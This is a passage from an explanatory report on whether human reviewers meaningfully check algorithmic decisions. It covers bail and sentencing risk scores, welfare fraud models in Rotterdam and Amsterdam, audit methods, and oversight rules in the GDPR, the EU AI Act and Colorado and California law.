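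Sentencing is harder to assess because judges have several legitimate aims. Virginia gave its judges a risk assessment to help them divert low-risk offenders from prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the tool changed judges' sentences, but that judges departed from its recommendations in systematic ways. As a result, it did not detectably reduce incarceration or improve public safety. Age, employment and marital status all predicted more leniency than the tool advised, while Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than it advised. A judge who spares a young offender prison may be showing mercy rather than misjudging the risk, but that does not explain the racial difference. A 2019 version of the paper also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

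Judges who follow recommendations at different rates can create a disparity that none of them intends. The economist Alex Albright found that, in Kentucky, recommendations for lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. An earlier version of the study found that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants.

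### A trial that found no effect

Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) reported the first randomised field trial of a pretrial risk score. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about a defendant and their record. The judge in the study received it only in a randomly chosen set of cases.

In a trial of 1,891 cases, the judge followed the score's recommendation about 70% of the time when it was available, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, but made wrong decisions about reoffending at much the same rate as without it. With only one judge in the trial, the result might not hold for others, who could use the same score better or worse.

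A later analysis of the trial, also described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that the tool's recommendations would have led to more errors than the judge's own decisions. The tool recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended. Whether overrides help depends on the tool as well as the person using it, so an organisation that had read only the study of 62 judges might have restricted this judge's overrides and made the decisions worse.

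### Review in name only

Unlike staff in the cases above, company doctors at the US health insurer Cigna reportedly had almost no opportunity to think about their decisions. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, 2023) describes software that flagged claims when a test did not match the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. Doctors then signed off the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

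Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software simply matched codes, did not use AI, and sped up payment for routine tests. It also said the check took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. A patient could still receive an unexpected bill. Whether or not the software counts as AI, nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a doctor working at that pace could not have added any fact the software lacked.

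A high acceptance rate is weaker evidence that staff aren't really checking the recommendations. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to score the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again, and the score affects how much protection she receives. The New York Times reported in *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her.* (2024) that, according to officials, officers accepted the scores about 95% of the time, although their training allows them to override the scores. The newspaper also cited a judicial review of 98 killings, in which 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk.

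Those deaths show that some low scores had terrible consequences, but they don't show how often the scores were wrong, because the review began with women who had been killed. The 95% figure also doesn't show whether officers examined each case and agreed with the score or simply accepted it. To find out, someone would need to know what information the officers checked and how many of the accepted scores were wrong.

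### Why an override rate proves little

The override rate mixes two kinds of decision. With *w* as the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* as the catch rate and *f* as the false override rate,

override rate = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *f*.

Very different reviews can therefore produce the same rate. In each row below, reviewers override 125 of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations.

| Review | Wrong recommendations | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors after review |
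|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 125 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Fairly discerning | 50 | 60% | 10% | 115 |
| Random | 40 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 155 |

An organisation that logged only the overrides would record a 12.5% override rate every time. The field studies have the same problem, because similar rates accompanied different results. The best and worst bail judges overrode at similar rates. In Colorado, when teams could see the score, they investigated high-scoring children no more often, but children's outcomes improved.

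A change in the override rate can also be misleading. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal after the election, and misconduct had barely changed. A manager who saw fewer overrides might have thought the judges were making better use of the algorithm, when they were probably responding to public scrutiny.

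The override rate is more useful alongside an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong. If 20% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override only 5% of all recommendations, they catch at most a quarter of the errors, even if every override is right. A low override rate is therefore a sign of weak review only when the system's error rate is known to be much higher.

It is hard to check whether the overrides were right because the judge's decision determines which outcomes can be observed, a problem called selective labels. Suppose a judge jails 100 defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and releases 100 whom it would have jailed. Of those released, 80 return to court and commit no crime, so those 80 overrides look right. Nobody can observe what the 100 jailed defendants would have done if released. If all of them would have behaved well, 80 of the 200 overrides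 were right (40%). If none would have, 180 were right (90%).

An override may also change the outcome. If investigating a low-scoring family leads to help that keeps a child safe, the override will look unnecessary. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem in the Colorado trial by comparing hospital visits for all the children in two randomly chosen groups, so they did not have to decide whether any particular override was right.

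## What do audits find that case review misses?

A system audit can show whether reviewers catch errors and whether a system fails a whole group of people. Neither an override rate nor a single case can show this. Journalists, public audit offices, academics and the organisations that run the systems all carry out such audits.

### The steps of an audit

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a process for organisations that audit their own systems before launch. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. During scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could harm, and during mapping they identify the people who build and use it. During reflection, they compare the test results with the expectations they set at the start and decide what has to change.

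An audit of a system already in use can also draw on real decisions. Suppose a benefits agency uses software to pick people for investigation. The auditors first write down the decision (whom to investigate) and the harm (an intrusive investigation of someone who did nothing wrong). They then obtain the model, its training data and its logs, which should record what the system recommended, what staff saw and decided, and what the investigation found.

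The auditors can use these records to compare how often the system wrongly flags people in each group. They also trace how past cases entered the data. Experienced staff then examine a random sample of cases, ideally without knowing what the system recommended. The auditors report the faults, name who must correct them and set a date for repeating the tests.

Public audit offices have begun to standardise this work. In *Algoritmes getoetst*, the Dutch national audit office, Algemene Rekenkamer, tested government algorithms against a list of conditions from its earlier study. Utrecht's audit office, Rekenkamer Utrecht, found in *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport ‘Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes’* (2025) that city staff did not always follow the rules on algorithms, so it was not always clear whether they had done enough to reduce the risks.

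### Rotterdam's fraud score

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. Each year, the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients. Some had to send in documents, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted the toothbrushes.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the model, its code and its training data. Rotterdam had refused to release the training data but included it by accident in the code behind some charts.

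The reporters made two copies of the training data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and ran both through the model. With all other facts unchanged, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high-risk score. When the reporters varied language skills instead, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to get a high-risk score as people with good Dutch. The profile of a migrant mother, which combined several such traits, was more than five times as likely to get one as the profile of a single Dutch man.

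The training data were also a poor match for the city's welfare recipients. They included 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of that size would have had about 880. Age affected the score more than anything else. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample that the city investigated. Some people were in the training data because of anonymous tips, or because the city had targeted a particular group.

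An investigator visiting a young mother could not see what her score would have been if she were a man. The results of the visits would not have raised much suspicion about the model either. Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection, which suggests that investigators found violations, some of them honest mistakes, in about three out of ten flagged cases, compared with two out of ten cases chosen at random.

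People who looked at the whole system did notice problems. In its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie*, the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned that the model's use of low literacy as a proxy could bias its results. It also found that nobody had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms and that there was no complete list of them. The model's code included a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script. The city says it suspended the model after similar internal tests revealed bias that it could not remove.

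Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that someone could have identified the biases before launch by examining the categories of input. The system had 315 inputs, including about 20 on language and some that recorded caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

Lighthouse Reports did not get the results of the investigations, so it could show that the model gave women and parents higher scores, but not whether the model was wrong about them more often.

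### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam set out to avoid such problems with Smart Check, a model that predicted which welfare applications needed investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project, which began in 2019. The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant. They left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose predictions staff could trace to particular facts. The city consulted its data protection officer and the firm Deloitte, and both approved.

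A council of benefit recipients and advocates objected to the model, and the city dropped some variables in response. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city tested the first version on nearly a year of recent applications. Investigators re-examined those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the results broken down by group, which show that which group the bias seems to harm can depend on the measure used.

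| Measure, first version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks harsher on non-Dutch applicants by every measure except the last. But investigators normally see only flagged applications, so they could have estimated only the last measure from their own work. Their experience would have suggested that the model was harsher on Dutch applicants.

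Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It used reweighting, which gives some training records more influence than others. Among applicants who had needed investigation, the city gave less weight to those with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. It did the reverse among applicants who had not needed investigation. The gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

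Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting one bias could leave others in place, for example against migrant women. Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened the gap in wrong flags between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not examined.

In the summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

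Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a cut-off that was too low, but has no firm explanation for the reversal. Chance may have played a part. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a relative gap of 22% or more between the sexes would arise about one time in six even if the model treated them alike. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, such a gap would arise only about one time in 30.

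The city ended the pilot in November 2023 because it could not rule out that the model discriminated, although the project's manager wanted another year of testing. It had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Applications went back to caseworkers, even though the city's own tests had found that caseworkers, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. The city might never have learned this about its staff without the audit.

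Accounts differ on whether caseworkers also assessed the applications in the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says in its technical account that the model replaced the caseworkers. If it did, the city could not compare the two on the same applications, so it could not tell which was less fair.

Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving the reporters individual records, so they designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. This arrangement could make other public systems easier to audit, but the auditors have to trust the organisation they are examining. Amsterdam could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

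### Testing whether a system predicts the wrong thing

Comparing error rates helps little if the recorded outcome is the wrong one. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives an example from UK benefits. DWP wanted to find fraud but used inaccurate claims as a proxy outcome, and some inaccuracies are honest errors. A model trained on that proxy may be good at finding people who struggle with forms. A reviewer who checked its flags would find real inaccuracies, so the flags would look correct.

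Coston proposes a test of discriminant validity, which means that a measure does not capture something it is not meant to capture. The auditor chooses a permitted outcome, such as proven fraud, and an impermissible one, such as honest error or a person's race. The auditor then converts each person's score into a probability of each outcome and measures the loss, which is a penalty that grows as the probability gets further from what happened. The system passes if

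average loss for the impermissible outcome > average loss for the permitted outcome,

and the difference is too large to be a plausible result of chance. A system that does not pass may be predicting the wrong thing, or the auditor may have too few cases to tell.

Coston demonstrated the test on a model of law-school success, not on DWP's model. The law-school model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. It passed the test for gender but not for race. For 91% of students, race was easier to predict than first-year grades, final grades or passing the bar exam. A version trained to hide race also failed.

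The 91% figure exaggerates the problem because 93% of the students were white. Even a model that gave every student a 93% chance of being white would have a small loss for nearly all of them. The AUC is better evidence because it measures how well a score ranks people and does not depend on how common the outcome is. It was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades, so the concern remains.

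In a benefits audit, the same weakness could let a useless system pass. Suppose 3% of claims are fraudulent and 10% contain honest errors. A score that carries no information would have an average squared error of 0.029 for fraud and 0.090 for honest error. The fraud figure is lower only because fraud is rarer. Coston recalibrates scores for each outcome to make the losses comparable, but this does not remove the effect, so an auditor should also compare the AUCs.

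COMPAS, the risk score for criminal defendants, did not pass the test for race or for being under 25. Its AUC was 0.70 for rearrest and 0.69 for being under 25, so it distinguished defendants under 25 from older ones about as well as it distinguished those who were rearrested from those who were not. But the data leave out defendants whom judges detained, so, as Coston points out, the test is subject to the same selection bias as the data. An audit that relies on old case files therefore needs a random check sample or another remedy for missing outcomes.

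### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bans employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use such a tool.

The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the rate at which the tool selects people from the group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. The ratio does not measure whether the tool selected suitable people, so a tool that chose applicants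 at random would score close to 1 for every large group.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, so the results may include few or none of its own applicants. Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants, and at least one of these used randomly generated scores.

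In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Suppose that 50 more people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all of them were women, the tool's selection rate for women could be anywhere from 27% (40 of 150, if it selected none of them) to 60% (90 of 150, if it selected all of them), and the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The figure was 28% when they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data resembled the others.

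*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so the missing documents do not prove that anyone broke it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

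Two employers could therefore use the same software, but only one would need an audit. An employer whose recruiters make the final choice may conclude that it is exempt, even if the recruiters follow biased recommendations as closely as participants did in the résumé experiment. It could then skip an audit that might have shown that the recruiters' review was ineffective.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's enforcement agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that conducts bias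 audits under the law, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

### Which outputs reach a reviewer?

Some organisations send only uncertain outputs to a person, so the rule that selects them limits how many errors case review can catch. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a paper on AI in public services, shows how much such a rule can depend on technical details. Yorke used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. She tried eight reasonable set-ups, varying features such as whether the instructions included examples or asked for reasoning.

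The eight set-ups were about equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%, but they disagreed on the label for 24.3% of the questions. Agreement did not guarantee a correct answer. For 191 questions, all eight gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one.

Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that sent an output to a reviewer if the model's confidence score was below 0.99. Depending on the set-up, the rule selected between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs. In the standard set-up, it selected 36.0%, which included about two-thirds of the labels that differed from the human coders'. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule selected about 11 of the 1,200 outputs. Even perfect reviewers could then have corrected at most 3% of the roughly 378 labels that differed.

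The contrast arises partly because Yorke's procedure for extracting scores could pick up a score from before the final answer when the model reasoned first. The experiment therefore does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident, and it did not test any reviewers. But a public body could make the same mistake and believe that people were checking its doubtful cases.

Yorke also examined 37 UK and EU policy documents. The documents generally call for organisations to test their systems and provide human oversight, but do not consistently require organisations to report how they select outputs for review. An auditor can check that selection by counting the errors in a random sample of unreviewed outputs.

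## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

Some laws on automated decisions exempt an organisation from most of their duties if it can show that a person really made the decision. Others require human review. Both kinds of law need a test that distinguishes a reviewer from someone who approves whatever the software proposes.

### Signatures that do not count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

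The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer. Official guidance therefore requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*). The reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the decision, and must weigh the recommendation alongside all other relevant information.

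The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software signalled fraud, and argued that specialist staff had checked the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown what those staff knew or that their role was much more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as automated. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The score may therefore count as an automated decision even if a bank employee signs off on the final outcome.

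In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other deactivations, some for suspected fraud and some for low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026), a notice from the French regulator that received the drivers' complaint, reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Uber is appealing and says people are now involved.

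### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard, override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

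Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since planted errors misled even the physicians in Pakistan who had trained in evaluating AI output. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) likewise point out in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that the oversight requirement assumes people can oversee algorithms effectively, although studies have found that they often do so poorly. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate, so an organisation could appoint a trained, authorised overseer who misses most of the errors.

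These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU has delayed them. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, tells insurers that they have a "16-month runway". Sixteen months from the original date is December 2027, the latest start date that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 for these uses.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has the most detailed definition of a real review. Under its *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, "meaningful human review" requires a trained person with authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. They must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of input used and the main factors behind the output.

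The act lets a person who is refused a job, a loan or a benefit request such a review, and the organisation must provide it "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act does not require a review before every decision. It also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so it may not cover software like Rotterdam's.

All of this applies only if the software "materially influences" the decision, which an employer could easily deny. The state's Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that reverse the burden of proof. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), from a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. If software produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person, and the employer looks at it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it influenced the decision.

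In one example from the rules, a hiring manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. An employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the first name on a ranked list. Useful evidence includes proof that the manager independently analyzed substantial other information and had enough time, relevant expertise and the authority to do so. The employer can also point to a decision that went against the software.

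An employer that shows the score had no effect on a decision is exempt from the act's notice and review duties for that decision, but evidence of a careful process does not prove this. Participants in the University of Washington experiment could read every résumé and choose freely, yet they largely copied the AI's bias. Decisions that differ from the software's recommendations are also weak evidence, because they may be mistaken or random.

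When a rejected candidate asks for a review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review, and may not use AI to assist. In its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months between publication of the final rules and the start of these requirements, and complained that the state had not estimated what the rules would cost businesses.

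The act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. In April 2026, a federal court paused enforcement in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against an earlier version of the law. According to Staney, the pause still holds and will end two weeks after the judge's ruling, and the adopted rules were not yet final in early December. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and organisations usually get 60 days to correct a violation first.

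### Privacy and dismissal rules in California

By contrast, California's new privacy rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, cover software only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that involvement counts if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules therefore don't cover software used by a recruiter who meets this test, even if its score strongly influences the choice.

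A separate law, SB 947, deals with discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) uses law firms' summaries to describe the law. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as work product, personnel records or interviews with witnesses. Employers may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or considers misleading. Workers cannot sue under the law, and penalties are up to $500 per violation.

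Corroboration means little if the other information comes from the same source as the recommendation. Suppose a warehouse system flags a worker for long idle periods. The reviewer finds three earlier warnings in the worker's file and takes them as confirmation, but the same system generated all three using data from the same faulty scanner. An account from a colleague who saw the scanner fail would be better evidence than any number of these warnings.

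### Which rules ask about the data?

The table compares what four of these laws require. A dash means that the law, its official guidance or, for SB 947, the law firms' summaries set out no specific requirement.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | EU AI Act | Colorado SB 26-189 and rules | California SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Competence to change the decision | Competence, training and an understanding of the system's limits | Training, and information about the output's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors | Enough to judge whether the output is misleading |
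| Time | — | — | Reasonable time helps to rebut the presumption | — |
| Authority | To change the decision | To disregard, override or stop the system | To approve, change or override the decision | Employer may not use an uncorroborated output |
| Independent evidence | All relevant information | Two people must separately confirm certain biometric matches | Relevant primary evidence that is available | Information that supports the output |
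| Records | General duty to demonstrate compliance | System logs, for at least six months | Records that show compliance, for three years | Written notice to the worker |
| Training data | — | Origin, labelling, gaps and bias | Categories of data, as far as the developer knows them | — |

Only the AI Act deals in any depth with how the data were made. Article 10 requires developers to examine where the data came from, how people labelled them and what they are supposed to measure. Developers must also look for gaps and possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. These requirements cover most of the nine questions in the working list, including those about proxy outcomes and feedback loops. Article 10 does not mention selective labels, but a developer who looked properly for gaps should find them.

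Article 10 also requires data to be "sufficiently representative" without specifying which of several meanings of "representative" applies. Teodorescu and colleagues criticise the act for a similar omission, because it warns against discrimination but gives no measure of fairness.

The duties in Article 10 fall on the developer. An organisation that uses the system only has to ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them. The person reviewing a case may therefore learn little about the training data.

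Colorado's act requires less. A developer must describe the categories of training data "to the extent known", and an answer such as "past permit files" might be enough. Many suppliers gave answers of this kind on the GovAI Coalition's fact sheets. The developer must also disclose known limitations, but this requirement gives it no reason to look for unknown ones. The 2026 act removed the earlier Colorado law's duties concerning algorithmic discrimination, according to the National Law Review. A Colorado reviewer could meet every part of the legal definition without learning that a model predicts the cost of care instead of illness.

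### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised the discretion of staff, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded that all three approaches assume people can reliably judge when an algorithm is wrong, and that the evidence contradicts this.

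Green argued that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one, particularly if the software does not show how it reached it. He also complained that none of the seven policies defined "meaningful". Colorado has now defined it, though that does not make people better at finding errors.

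Green's other objection is that requiring review makes faulty systems look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, since a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them.

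Human review can also shift blame from the people who chose an algorithm to the staff who use it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Green holds those who chose to use such a system mainly responsible, and argues that an agency should improve an algorithm or stop using it if it expects staff to override it often.

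He proposes replacing this reliance on reviewers with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why it suits the decision. It would also need evidence that the algorithm improves staff's decisions and that the planned form of review works. The public would then examine the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

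Amsterdam's welfare project came close to Green's first stage, because the city dropped its model after a disappointing pilot. The council of benefit recipients had opposed the project much earlier but had no power to stop it. Green's second stage might have given it that power. The project also shows a difficulty with his proposal, since rejecting an algorithm leaves decisions to unaided staff, who may be biased too. An agency therefore needs to measure both the algorithm and the staff.

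Later evidence supports Green's demand for proof more than his general pessimism. Overrides by most of the 62 bail judges did harm, but the Colorado child-welfare teams made better choices when they had a score. Green also acknowledged that call workers in Allegheny County had corrected many wrong scores. Review works in some places, but simply requiring it everywhere does not show which ones.

### Why keep a reviewer at all?

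Green does not want governments to leave decisions to software, and some reasons for keeping a person involved hold even if reviewers miss many errors. One is contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. A claimant whose employer reported her wages late needs somebody who can listen to her explanation and restore her payment. Green objects that this right helps people only after they have been harmed, and only if they have the knowledge and means to use it. That is a good reason to prevent errors earlier and make appeals easier, but anyone who appeals still needs a person with the power to change the result.

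Reviewers can also consider facts that nobody recorded. Green describes the principle that government decisions should respond to individual circumstances, which fixed rules cannot always anticipate. Better software will reduce the number of unrecorded facts but not eliminate them, because some arise only after the system has produced its score, such as a new allegation made in a phone call. This argument is strongest where staff meet or speak to the person concerned.

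One argument for human review is that somebody should have to answer for a decision that changes a person's life. This can backfire if the reviewer had no real control over the decision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, because the reviewer takes the blame and protects the technology. Colorado's act offers one way to keep responsibility with the developer and the organisation using the system. In discrimination cases, it divides fault between them according to their share of the blame, and it generally voids contracts in which one agrees to cover the other's liability for its own discrimination.

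## How should an organisation set up the review?

Laws can require a reviewer with training and authority, but the organisation still has to decide which cases the reviewer sees, what information they get and how long they have. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of the system as a whole, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties. People in one layer can pass a problem to another. The EDPS paper gives advice on working conditions, training and audits.

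Much of this advice is expert judgement. Gaube and colleagues tried their planning template on four uses of AI, but they did not measure whether it prevents harm. The procedure below therefore shows how well evidence supports each step. It also names one person or team responsible for each step, because in the hiring case they found a risk that two overseers would each leave problems to the other.

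| Step | Who is responsible | Basis for the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide whether to use the system | A senior manager, advised by the data team and experienced staff | Judgement, which a pilot can test |
| 2. Set limits on use | The same manager | Judgement |
| 3. Choose which cases get review | The data team, after the manager decides which errors are worse | A test on chest X-rays |
| 4. Equip the reviewer | The head of the reviewing staff | Experiments with mixed results |
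| 5. Record decisions and reasons | The case reviewer | Judgement |
| 6. Measure results | Auditors independent of the reviewers and the supplier | Standard statistics |
| 7. Stop the system if it crosses a threshold | A named officer outside the team that runs it | Judgement about the threshold, statistics about when the system has crossed it |

### Whether to use the system, and for what

The manager needs answers to the nine questions about the data, and also needs a pilot that compares staff alone, the system alone, and staff using the system. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) argues that pilots and audits of fraud-detection tools should examine how staff use the tools as well as the model's accuracy.

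A plan to review every recommendation does not justify buying a poor system. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in several cases. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch the mistakes, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

If the pilot goes well, the manager limits which people, decisions and actions staff may use the system for. The benefits agency in the earlier example did not use the system for self-employed people, and it let a recommendation trigger a check but not a suspension of payments. The EDPS advises building such limits into the software, because it is not enough for staff to know them.

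Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who supervise AI agents and found that they, too, set controls before giving an agent a task, as well as checking its work afterwards. Some of their later checks were shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The interviews show what developers do but not how many mistakes it prevents.

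### Which cases to review

An organisation with few cases and serious consequences can review them all. Others have to choose which cases to review. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) show in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that a reviewer's extra knowledge improves a decision only if it could change the action. Selecting the cases where reviewers know the most that the system does not can therefore waste their time.

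Suppose a correct decision to treat a sick patient is worth 5 and a correct decision not to treat a healthy one is worth 1. Treatment is then the better choice whenever the chance of disease is above one in six. If the model puts the chance at 60%, and a radiologist's reading would move it to 40% or 80%, the patient gets treatment either way. If the model puts it at 20%, and the reading would move it to 10% or 35%, the reading could change the decision. The value of a review is the average, over the possible readings, of

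value of the best action after the reading − value of the action chosen without it.

For the first patient, the review is worth zero. For the second, there is a 60% chance that the reading lowers the probability to 10%. Treating would then be worth 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and not treating 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the review is worth 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.24.

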